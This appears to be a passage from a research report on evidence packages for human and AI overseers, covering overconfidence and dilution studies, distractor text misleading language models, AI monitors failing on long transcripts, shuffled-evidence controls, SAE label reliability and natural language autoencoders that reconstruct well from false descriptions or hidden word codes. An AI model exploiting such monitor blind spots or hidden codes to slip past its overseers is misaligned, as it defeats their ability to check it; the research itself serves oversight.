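The remedies also differ. Shortening the package should relieve overload, and removing irrelevant items should prevent dilution even if the package stays long. Overseers with false confidence need a warning about which items overlap, or feedback on how often confident judgments are right.

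### Experts who grew surer

The classic evidence for false confidence comes from people doing tasks unrelated to AI. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes Paul Slovic's experiment with eight experienced horse-race handicappers. Each handicapper looked at 88 facts from a typical past-performance chart, such as the weight a horse would carry and the number of days since its last race, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 facts he would most want to have. He then received disguised data on 40 real races and predicted the top five horses in each race four times, once with each amount of information.

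Average accuracy did not change as the handicappers received more facts. Three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed the same, but all eight grew steadily more confident. Their confidence matched their accuracy when they had five facts and exceeded it when they had more.

The design made a large gain in accuracy unlikely, because each handicapper started with the five facts he considered most useful. He also judged the same races again each time he received more data, and repetition alone might have made him more confident. The sample was also small, with only eight people. Still, an interpretability tool that lists its strongest features first presents evidence in much the same order, so a reviewer who reads further down the list may also become more confident without becoming more accurate.

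In Stuart Oskamp's 1965 experiment, 32 clinical psychologists of varying experience read the case file of a relatively normal person in four instalments covering successive periods of life. After each instalment, they answered 25 questions about the person's personality, to which the researcher knew the correct answers. Heuer reports that their confidence rose strongly while their accuracy hardly improved.

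Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) later found the same gap in the three studies in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, where confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more relevant information. In one of these, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), experts on college football predicted the results of games. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the mental limits that keep them from using extra information well.

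Some information can even lower accuracy. In a betting experiment in *The illusion of knowledge* (2007), sports fans who knew the teams' names won less real money than fans who didn't, yet they believed the names improved their predictions. A familiar name brings to mind other beliefs that the reader may weigh badly. An SAE label such as "deception" could have a similar effect on a reviewer who already has strong ideas about deceptive AI.

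People are also bad at judging how much of the evidence they use. In one study that Heuer describes, stock market analysts predicted the long-term price growth of 50 securities and then explained how they had weighed each factor. A statistical model fitted to their predictions described their method better than they did. In at least eight studies of this kind, experts relied on fewer factors than they believed. An overseer who reports having considered all 20 items in a package may have based the verdict on two. A researcher can find out which items mattered by removing or changing them and checking whether the verdict changes.

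Heuer doesn't conclude that information is useless. He distinguishes four kinds, and they translate easily to evidence from inside a model:

| New information | Example for the omelette reviewer | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| More detail on a factor already considered | Five more labels about chocolate | More confidence, little accuracy |
| An additional factor | A logit-lens reading | Usually more confidence, little accuracy |
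| A corrected value for an important factor | The probe flags 40% of sound models, not 20% | Can change the judgment |
| Which factors matter and how they relate | Two of the tools read the same activation | Can change how the reader uses everything else |

Correcting the false-alarm rate lowers the probe's likelihood ratio from 4 to 2 and the probability of a hidden objective from 17% to 9.5%. That correction would improve the reviewer's accuracy more than any number of labels about chocolate. However, packages tend to contain the first two kinds of evidence, because tools produce them automatically. Heuer also notes that contradictory information can lower an analyst's confidence, so more evidence does not always make people surer.

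### Irrelevant details and the dilution effect

In experiments published in 1981, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley found that irrelevant information can weaken the effect of useful information. People who learned that a student studied 3 hours a week, or that a student studied 31, made confident guesses about the student's grades. When they also learned an irrelevant fact, such as how many plants the student kept, their guesses moved towards the average.

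In simple cases, it is plainly a mistake to lower a probability in response to neutral evidence, because that treats the evidence as counting against the hypothesis. Suppose one bag of beads is 70% white and 30% red, another is 30% white and 70% red, and two beads drawn from one of the bags are both white. If the bags were equally likely at the start, the probability that the beads came from the mostly white bag is now 84%. If the next two beads are one white and one red, the likelihood ratio for the new pair is (0.7 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.7) = 1, so the probability should stay at 84%.

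Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the task with 160 undergraduates. This time, some students expected to justify their judgments in a recorded interview, while others knew their answers were confidential. All could predict the average grade of 3.0 if they thought the information was useless. The table shows how far their predictions moved from 3.0.

| | Study hours only | Study hours and irrelevant details |
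|---|---|---|
| Answers confidential | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Expected to justify answers | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The useless details affected the students who had to justify themselves more. Their written thoughts suggest that this was because they worked hard to find meaning in everything. One decided that the cheerfulness of the student being judged showed superficiality, and another that not dating anyone for more than two months showed emotional instability. A second scenario, about a therapy patient who might be a child abuser, produced a similar pattern.

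This result is a concern for overseers of AI models, who usually have to write a report. A reviewer who must account for every label in a package might invent a role for "ingredient lists" in a theory of hidden motives. But accountability helped when the extra details were informative and pointed the same way as the study hours. Accountable students then made better use of the details, and their judgments moved further from the average than the other students' did.

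Dilution also lowered confidence, whereas extra information raised it in Slovic's races. Students given irrelevant or contradictory details rated their confidence at 3.99 on average, compared with 5.13 for students given only the useful information or additional support for it. Extra information seems to make people more confident when it fits what they already think and less confident when it doesn't, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

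The dilution effect is in some doubt. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, a preregistered study, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) gave the grade-prediction task to 796 people and found no dilution. Their sample was about five times as large as Tetlock and Boettger's, which had only 20 students for each figure in the table above. For this task, the larger study deserves more weight.

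Other researchers have found the effect but explain it differently. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues asked people to judge likelihood ratios for simple visual stimuli, so that the researchers could check each answer against the correct one. People judged the mixture of useful and useless evidence accurately but overestimated the useful evidence when they saw it alone, apparently because they guessed at the missing features. If overseers do the same, reducing a package to its one informative label could make them overreact to that label.

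The content of the irrelevant details also matters. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that a useless detail weakens a prediction when it makes a person seem less typical of a category, and can strengthen the prediction when it makes the person seem more typical. For an overseer, the label "cooking instructions" might make a model seem harmless and "evaluation and scoring" might make it seem guilty, even if neither label is diagnostic.

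*The conversational basis for the dilution effect* offers a more practical explanation. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker mentions something because it is relevant. The researchers gave participants information about a product and found dilution, but the effect disappeared when participants had reason to doubt that everything they read was relevant. A package could therefore include one sentence explaining that a program selected the labels automatically and that most will be irrelevant to the question. This is easy to test with human overseers.

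### Language models and irrelevant text

A language model overseer doesn't tire or skim as a person does, but irrelevant text can still mislead it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but didn't change the correct answer. Adding the passage lowered average accuracy by about 12 percentage points, from 59%, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. The study tested problem-solving, so its relevance to oversight is indirect.

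Volume can't explain this, because the typical problem was 226 words long and the typical irrelevant passage only 37, far less than any of these models can read at once. The passage diverted the reasoning. When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, adding the passage lowered the share of responses with correct reasoning from 58% to 46%, but the final answer followed from the stated reasoning almost as often as before (86% and 85%). A supervisor who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would have noticed very little change.

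Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not detectably reduce the harm from the irrelevant passage. Models that reason at length before answering were more accurate overall, but the passage lowered their accuracy about as much as it did for other models. The evidence for the title's claim about confidence is weaker. In a separate test, the models rated problems with the irrelevant passage as 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale, a difference that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.071). A difficulty rating also doesn't state how confident a model is in a particular answer.

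*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that the more closely irrelevant text resembled the question, the less accurate models were and the longer they reasoned. Longer irrelevant text did not lengthen the reasoning, so the models were apparently mistaking similar text for useful information and working through it. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) similarly found that models trained to reason mentioned irrelevant visual details more often than their base models did, especially in wrong answers, and often used these details as supporting evidence.

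Feature labels are likely to be distractors of this troublesome kind. An AI overseer looking for a model that games its grader won't be misled by a label about Shakespeare, but it may base an argument on the label "evaluation and scoring", even if that label also appears in nearly every model that doesn't game its grader.

*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a model's reasoning about a problem is shorter when the problem follows unrelated text, in this case a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, than when it appears alone. An AI overseer given a very long package might therefore think too little about the useful items, or too much about the misleading ones, depending on what else the package contains.

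*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces part of the problem to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. When these heads attended to an irrelevant statement, the model's direct support for the correct answer fell. This looks like dilution, since the useful information was still present but had less effect. However, a drop in a model's internal score for a word may not have the same cause as a student's revised guess about grades.

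Length affects some AI overseers far more than others. In one test in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven AI monitors that were nearly perfect on short transcripts did little better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their results on short transcripts predicted this. So a company that tests its AI overseer on short packages can't assume it will do well on long ones.

### When a longer account makes an AI overseer suspicious

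Extra material can also change how readily an overseer objects. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI overseers check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each recommendation either met all of the user's criteria or broke exactly one, in which case the reviews always included the one that revealed the error. Every overseer judged each recommendation in four versions: with no account of how the assistant had reached it, with a short summary of that process, with a detailed walk through every criterion, and with a detailed account that also claimed the assistant had double-checked the critical criterion. The accounts were black-box evidence and contained claims about checking rather than new facts.

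Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers caught at least 99% of the errors with every kind of account, so thorough-looking accounts did not lull them into missing errors. But detailed accounts could lead them to reject more correct recommendations. When the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

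Signal detection theory separates an overseer's ability to tell good work from bad, called sensitivity, from its readiness to reject, called the criterion. With *z* converting a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve,

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A higher d′ means overseers discriminate better, and a more negative c means they reject more readily. d′ rose from 2.42 with no account to 2.66 with a detailed one, while c fell from −0.94 to −1.59. The overseers could still tell good recommendations from bad, but they demanded more before accepting one. Because they caught almost every error from the start, the experiment can't show whether a polished account would hide a subtler mistake.

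A shift of this size would make the omelette reviewer's rejections less informative. With these rates and a 5% base rate of flaws, a rejection would raise the probability of a flaw to about 12% without an account, but only to about 8% with a detailed one. Chen and colleagues calculate that when half of all items are flawed, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. The same calculation gives a ratio of nearly 300 when 5% of items are flawed.

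Length does not seem to be the main cause of the false alarms. They levelled off between the detailed account and the still longer one, and they fell sharply when the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant it described, which added very little text. With the longest account, the labels reduced the false alarm rate of the open-weight model Qwen3-Next-80B from 96% to 65%. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for false alarms were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, and this reason disappeared when the labels were added.

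A package of internal evidence could fail in the same way if it lists features without the prompt, token and layer they came from. Adding these details makes the package longer but probably easier to use. Even with labels, three of the five overseers rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew more detailed, often because no review positively confirmed a criterion. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed.

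Low confidence was a useful sign of error for some overseers but not for another. Gemma 3 27B's confidence averaged 76% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91% when it correctly accepted one. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the averages were 94.4% and 94.9%, so a company couldn't filter out that model's false alarms by discarding its less confident verdicts.

### Choosing items for what they add

The number of items in an evidence package is a poor guide to how useful the package will be. Qwen3-14B did better with five feature descriptions than with three, but 37 irrelevant words misled much stronger models. A better criterion is human-complementary value, which is what each item adds to the information the overseer already uses.

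*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) tested this idea with people and AI models that made decisions together. People improved more over their unaided performance when the model supplied more information they weren't already using. *ComplLLM* (2026) uses the amount of such information as a training target, so that a language model learns to point out signals in a text that a decision-maker has missed.

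An interpretability tool trained in this way would leave "chocolate in recipes" out of the omelette package and keep the remark about grader bias. Training it would require a record of the verdicts reviewers reach from the recipe and the model's excuse alone, and enough models with known flaws to show which other items distinguish flawed models from sound ones. Novices and experts miss different things, so the best package for one reviewer might be poor for another.

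## What changes when only the evidence package changes?

A fair comparison of evidence packages gives the same overseer the same case and changes only the evidence. Yoo's experiment on policy passages comes closest to this. The overseer was a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, not a person. It had to report what a passage of law or policy requires, of whom, and where in the text the requirement appears. People graded the reports.

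### Ten packages for each passage

Yoo took 60 passages from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. A second small model, Gemma 2 2B, processed each passage, and interpretability tools turned its activations into evidence. Each report depended on four things:

report = f(passage, rubric, overseer, package).

Yoo fixed the first three and varied the package in ten ways, which gave 600 reports. In one condition the overseer had only the passage and the rubric. In another it also had a "surface" package, which listed the sentences that scored highest when a program counted words such as "risk" and "provider". Five packages each held the output of a single tool. A combined package held four kinds of internal evidence: SAE labels, logit-lens words, steering records and the prose surrogates. A hybrid package added the surface items to the combined one. The last condition was a shuffled control,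 in which the overseer was not told that its combined package came from a different passage.

The prompt told the overseer to treat the passage as the primary source of truth and the items as hypotheses or pointers, and to cite an item only if it directly supported a finding.

Before seeing any reports, five graders wrote a brief for each passage listing its issues, actors and obligations. They then scored the 240 reports from four of the conditions on scales from 1 to 5. Correctness measures how well the report matches the brief, grounding measures how well the passage's own words support the report's claims, and usefulness measures whether the report would help an auditor notice the issue. Misuse, where lower is better, covers overreading, overciting and relying on irrelevant internal evidence.

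| Package | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Combined internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Shuffled internal | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With internal evidence alone, the overseer still got the main points right but tied them less closely to the passage. Compared with the surface package, grounding was worse in 53 of 60 cases and usefulness was worse in 41. The hybrid package brought grounding back up, and its reports were more useful than those from the surface package in 17 cases and less useful in three.

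The first three correctness scores are too close to rank. On a subset of 20 passages, two graders gave the same correctness score only 48% of the time. Their weighted kappa was 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The graders also may not have judged the scales separately. For the surface package, correctness and usefulness scores have the same distribution (19 fours and 41 fives), and for the shuffled package the two distributions have the same shape, shifted by one point.

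Agreement on misuse was much better, with a kappa of 0.88, but two of the four misuse scores were almost inevitable. The surface reports had no internal evidence to misuse, and all 60 scored 1. All 60 shuffled reports scored 5, since any shuffled item they cited was irrelevant. Comparing the combined and hybrid packages, which contained the same internal evidence, is more informative. Misuse was somewhat lower when the passage's own sentences accompanied that evidence.

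### Evidence from the wrong passage

A shuffled control gives the reviewer evidence in the same format but from a different case. Someone reviewing a model's answer about omelettes might receive a package computed from another model's answer about train times. If the reviewer reports the same confidence as with the right package, that confidence can't have come from information in the evidence about the model under review.

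The control also splits the effect of a package into two parts:

combined − none = (shuffled − none) + (combined − shuffled).

The effect of an evidence package has two parts: the effect of receiving a package of that form and length with the wrong content, and the effect of having the right content instead. In Yoo's scores, the second part is 0.97 points for correctness, 0.58 for grounding and 1.37 for usefulness, so the overseer did respond to content. The first part is unknown because the graders never scored the reports written from the passage alone. The surface package mostly repeated the passage, so reports written with it are a rough substitute. Compared with those, reports written with the wrong evidence scored about one point lower on correctness, and reports written with the right evidence scored no higher.

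The number of citations did not reliably show whether the evidence came from the right passage. The overseer made 3.87 citations per report with the surface package and 10.13 with the combined one, but it also made 9.65 with the shuffled package, whose evidence came from the wrong passage. An automatic check that every cited item exists in the package would have passed the shuffled reports.

A busy supervisor might do the same. Of the 60 shuffled reports, 39 scored 4 for correctness, meaning they were largely right about the passage even though they cited evidence unrelated to it. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak, and only one of those named an internal tool. When irrelevant text misleads language models on other tasks, it usually produces a wrong answer that someone can catch, whereas here the conclusion was often sound and only the cited evidence was worthless.

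Yoo didn't test whether people make the same mistake. The nearest human evidence comes from a different task, judging chatbot answers that include links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions each to a chatbot and rate their trust in the answers. Some participants saw random citations, which were links that belonged to other people's questions. Random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one did. Participants moved the mouse over a link to inspect it for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links. When they inspected random links, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

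Other studies of human readers differ on how much irrelevant citations persuade. In *Search Arena* (2025), where users chose between answers from AI search tools, irrelevant citations made users more likely to choose an answer, almost as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). But *SciArena* (2025) found that users of a platform for questions about scientific literature clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations in total and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. These readers could compare a citation with the claim beside it, while an overseer who sees only a feature label has much less to compare.

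### Confidentiality and complaints

One of Yoo's cases illustrates the scores. Its passage consists of two articles from China's rules on recommendation algorithms. Article 29 requires people who inspect these systems to keep what they learn confidential. Article 30 lets anyone report a violation and requires the authorities to deal with reports promptly.

| Package | What the overseer reported | Correctness, grounding, usefulness, misuse |
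|---|---|---|
| Surface | Both duties, with some gaps in the supporting text | 5, 4, 5, 1 |
| Combined internal | Mainly confidentiality and legal liability | 5, 3, 4, 2 |
| Hybrid | Confidentiality, the right to complain and the duty to handle complaints | 5, 5, 5, 2 |
| Shuffled internal | Part of the confidentiality duty, with evidence about transparency from another passage | 4, 2, 3, 5 |

The internal evidence was related to the passage but led the overseer to focus on one of the passage's two subjects. With the surface sentences back in the package, the overseer covered both subjects and used the internal evidence only as secondary support. The graders still gave the narrower report full marks for correctness, so that scale was apparently too lenient to reflect a missing article.

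The hybrid package did not help in every case. In one case, a passage from the EU's AI Act exempted certain systems from the high-risk category, but never systems that profile people. With the hybrid package, the overseer called the exempt systems "low risk", which is a different legal category. Its report scored no better than the surface report on correctness, grounding or usefulness, and worse on misuse.

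### Anchoring or volume?

Yoo hypothesizes that sentences from the passage anchor the report and keep internal evidence in a supporting role. The hybrid package was also the largest, so its small gain in usefulness over the surface package could have come from the amount of evidence or its variety.

The comparison with the combined package is better evidence for anchoring. The hybrid package had only about three more items than the combined one, yet grounding rose from 3.25 to 4.50. Volume alone is unlikely to explain this increase, because it would have to hurt at 20 items and help at 23. But the added items were sentences from the passage, and the grounding scale rewards reports for using the passage's words, so part of the gain may come from giving the overseer suitable quotations.

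Across the graded reports, larger packages were associated with more misuse (a rank correlation of 0.455) but not with more usefulness (−0.029). The misuse correlation pools all the conditions, including the one with the smallest package, which had no internal evidence to misuse.

More fundamentally, this task leaves little room for internal evidence to help. An overseer that can read the passage has nearly everything it needs, and the surface score is already 4.68 out of 5. The experiment is therefore much better at detecting harm from internal evidence than benefit. In an audit for hidden behaviour, such as AuditBench, the target model's replies may reveal far less, so internal evidence could add more.

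Yoo proposes several further conditions to separate these explanations.

| Proposed condition | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A hybrid package with a cap on its size | Whether anchoring helps when volume stays the same |
| Surface items with shuffled internal evidence | Whether the passage's sentences protect against irrelevant evidence |
| Numbers only, or internal evidence with the labels hidden | Whether readable words cause the misplaced trust |
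| Evidence the overseer can see but not cite | Whether evidence changes the findings or only the citations |
| A different overseer or a stricter prompt | Whether the pattern is specific to Qwen 2.5 7B |

Grading the 60 reports that the overseer already wrote from the passage alone would take less work and would supply the missing baseline.

### Labels that are easy to read

With the combined package, the overseer cited 93.2% of the available SAE labels, 33.9% of the logit-lens records, 3.1% of the steering records and 2.8% of the prose surrogates. With the shuffled package, it cited 95.9% of the SAE labels. Yoo attributes the high rates for SAE labels to broad, readable labels such as "transparency" and "accountability", which seem to fit almost any policy passage.

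These percentages are hard to compare because the packages held far fewer SAE labels than logit-lens records. The overseer cited SAE labels 68 times and logit-lens records 232 times, which implies that the 60 packages held about 73 SAE labels, little more than one each, and about 11 logit-lens records each. The overseer may have cited some items because they were the only ones of their kind. Readability also can't be the whole explanation, because the surrogates were written in full sentences and the overseer almost never cited them. It may have avoided them because of their caveats, or because they restated SAE labels. Since the surrogates only rephrased labels and other SAE data, their low citation rate predicts little about how often the overseer would cite real activation oracles or NLAs.

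A smaller comparison, in which the graders scored single-tool reports for 20 passages, suggests that the context around a label matters. When people had revised the SAE labels and the package gave the layer, the activating text and a caveat, grounding averaged 3.15 and misuse 3.25. With raw labels and no such context, grounding fell to 1.25 and misuse rose to 4.00, although correctness barely changed (3.45 and 3.30). The wording and the context changed together, so either could be responsible. Genuine logit-lens evidence scored 2.40 for correctness here, well below the 3.63 for shuffled evidence in the main results, so the two rounds of grading are probably not comparable.

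Shen (2026), in *SAE-Audit*, tested more directly whether labels are useful by themselves. The reader was again an AI model, deepseek-v4-flash, but the task was to predict the outcomes of clinical trials, such as whether a trial would finish or stop early. A smaller model processed each trial's protocol, and Shen gave the reader the names of the medical concepts its SAE features detected. In the full version, each name came with its measured association with past outcomes:

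effect of concept j = P(outcome | concept j present) − P(outcome).

A typical line was that trials requiring laboratory confirmation of cancer were clearly more likely to end early. The table gives averages over five tasks with 250 trials each. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy rates for the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50.

| Evidence added | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
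|---|---|
| Concept names and descriptions | −0.7 |
| Names with the direction and strength of the association | +10.6 |
| The same, with every direction reversed | −14.2 |

The names alone did not help, but information about how diagnostic each one was did. The full version also included the outcomes of similar past trials, so the gain did not come only from the figures beside each name. Shen also picked the best of several procedures for each task using the same trials, though using a single procedure for all tasks still gained 9.1 points.

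The reader did better with the evidence than with only the statistical model's verdict and probability. In predicting completion, its accuracy was 61.0% unaided, 65.7% with the verdict and probability, and 71.2% with the evidence.

The reversed evidence is a harsher test than shuffled evidence because every line is relevant and wrong. Deepseek-v4-flash mostly followed it, but GPT-5.6-terra, a stronger model, was harder to mislead. When the models revised draft predictions of trial completion after seeing reversed evidence, GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy stayed about the same (63.7, against 62.9 unaided), while deepseek-v4-flash lost 8.1 points. A better overseer than Qwen 2.5 7B might therefore misuse less of Yoo's evidence, though this comparison covers only one task.

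Even an accurate label can overstate how reliably a feature detects a meaning. A language model usually writes the label after reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether features whose labels described a meaning responded to the same sentence in other forms. The features missed the meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as in an English paraphrase. They also missed it more often in Serbian's Cyrillic script than in its Latin script, although converting one to the other changes no words. The fourfold figure is an upper bound, because Karne selected features that had already responded to the English sentence. Still, a reviewer could not tell from a label such as "deception" that the feature's failure to activate means less when the model is writing in Serbian.

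A label may also name something the target model represents but doesn't use. In a separate test of Gemma 2 2B, Yoo replaced activations from an altered prompt with those from the original and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the correct answer. For questions about whether a rule was binding, two of the model's 26 layers passed the test, restoring 20% and 14% of the preference when activations were replaced at the last token of the prompt. For questions about who held authority, no layer passed. Rewording the prompt removed the effect. In its reports, the overseer nevertheless cited broad labels as though they described how the model understood the policy.

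### A reliability score beside each label

One remedy is to show the reader how far to trust each label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that does this for a detector of AI-written text. The user pastes in a document and sees the verdict with a card for each of the most influential features. Each card shows the feature's label, a score for the label, the feature's contribution to the verdict, and how many human and AI texts in the training data activate it. The interface also highlights the words that activated the feature, and the user can exclude features whose labels score below a chosen threshold.

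To calculate the score, a language model uses only the label to predict how strongly each of 50 documents activates the feature. The score is the rank correlation between those predictions and the real activations, so 1 is perfect. Many labels fail similar tests. In Shen's study, only 1,772 of 11,082 feature names let a second model pick out the right passages reliably enough to pass.

The score does carry some information. Dugan and colleagues had a language model rewrite texts to remove whatever a label described, then compared the resulting change in the detector's verdict with the change from switching off the feature. The two changes had a correlation of 0.78 for the lowest-scoring quarter of the labels they used and 0.87 for the highest-scoring quarter.

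But a high score doesn't guarantee that a label is right. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". The label "Tom" is too broad, but it scores perfectly if "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data. A high score also doesn't show that the feature reflects anything the target model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that SAEs for models with random weights often scored about as well as SAEs for trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead randomised parts of the SAE and got an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. Yoo's shuffled control tests the reader, not the tool. To test the tool, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025)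 recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network.

The counts on each card may be more useful than the score, because they show how well a feature distinguishes one class from another. In a detector of AI-written peer reviews, the feature for the word "potential" appeared in 15,012 human reviews and 92,929 AI ones. A feature for a particular use of colons after bold headings appeared in 11 human reviews and 54,293 AI ones. Both labels scored well (0.88 and 0.86), but the second feature is far stronger evidence that a review is AI-written.

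Dugan and colleagues tested the detector and its labels, but not the people who would read the cards. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a similar tool, which shows a classifier's error rate on the texts that activate each feature. Five doctoral students who already knew about SAEs tried it in a usability pilot, which did not test the accuracy of their judgments. A shuffled control would suit both interfaces. Experimenters would give some readers cards from the wrong document, leave the cards' high scores unchanged, and count how many readers noticed.

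## Do plain-language explanations of activations inform overseers or mislead them?

The omelette reviewer can use the prose of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) more easily than a list of labels, but a paragraph can be wrong in more ways than a label. Most of the evidence on NLAs comes from AI readers. The closest experiments with human readers concern a different kind of explanation, the reasoning text that models write before they answer.

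### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make an NLA from two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description *z*. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and outputs an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation.

Both copies first learned from examples. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to keep track of to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. Claude never saw the activations, so its lists were educated guesses.

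The second stage needs no examples. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor's error is small, while the reconstructor adjusts to make the error smaller still. Together they minimise the reconstruction loss,

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. A separate penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its earlier writing style, so that the text remains readable English. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

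FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where *h̄* is the mean activation. An NLA that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

The loss does not measure whether the verbalizer's descriptions are true. If the verbalizer swapped the words "vanilla" and "chocolate" in every description, the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild the activations just as well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that a good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. A false sentence can also survive because the reconstructor ignores it, in which case it only takes up space in the description.

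### Good reconstructions from false sentences

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by corrupting the examples in the first stage of training. The researchers told Claude to write related nonsense about each snippet, trained an NLA on the results, and compared it with a normally trained one. Both NLAs read the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA had a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70 and the corrupted one 0.68, although 99.3% of the corrupted NLA's claims were false about the text.

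The corrupted NLA still had some true material to learn from, because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly, even when it invented everything else. Those words matter most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on Claude's final paragraphs, which describe the last word or fragment, reached 0.67. Training also removes some useless text. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every example, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

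Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in the output of a released NLA for the same model and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Of the 1,517 specific claims tested, only about 2% made a detectable difference when changed. The true figure is probably higher, because the test detected only 28% of topics that the activations were known to contain. But paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, while hiding their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to depend mainly on the gist.

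Dingeto also found codes like the chocolate and vanilla swap, though only in small artificial models where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor learned to rely on some false wording. A second reconstructor that had not trained with the verbalizer hardly used this wording but still benefited from the true claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their Claude NLAs and found little sign of them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. These tests would catch a code that depends on exact phrasing or word order, but they could miss one in which a word stands for something else, because a translator would still turn a false "vanilla" into "vanille".

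The loss can also fail to reward a statement that is true and useful. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that for activations scaled to length 1, the lowest expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all activations that fit the description. If an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, a description that says it is horizontal rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the description doesn't lower the expected error.

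Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. In tests on three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

### How much of the text is true?

Lek and colleagues also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One AI judge compared each claim in an NLA's description with the text the target model had been reading. Another AI saw only the description. It answered questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, then picked the true continuation from ten candidates.

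| Target model | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

So an AI reader can still learn a lot from a description that gets most of its details wrong. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but its guesses were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. However, the first column doesn't measure how often an NLA is wrong about the model. For example, if the target model infers that a user is Russian without saying so, an accurate description of that inference will have no support in the text.

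Larger models seem to have more accurate NLAs, but accuracy depends heavily on the type of claim. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was correct about 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people and things, and 24% for details.

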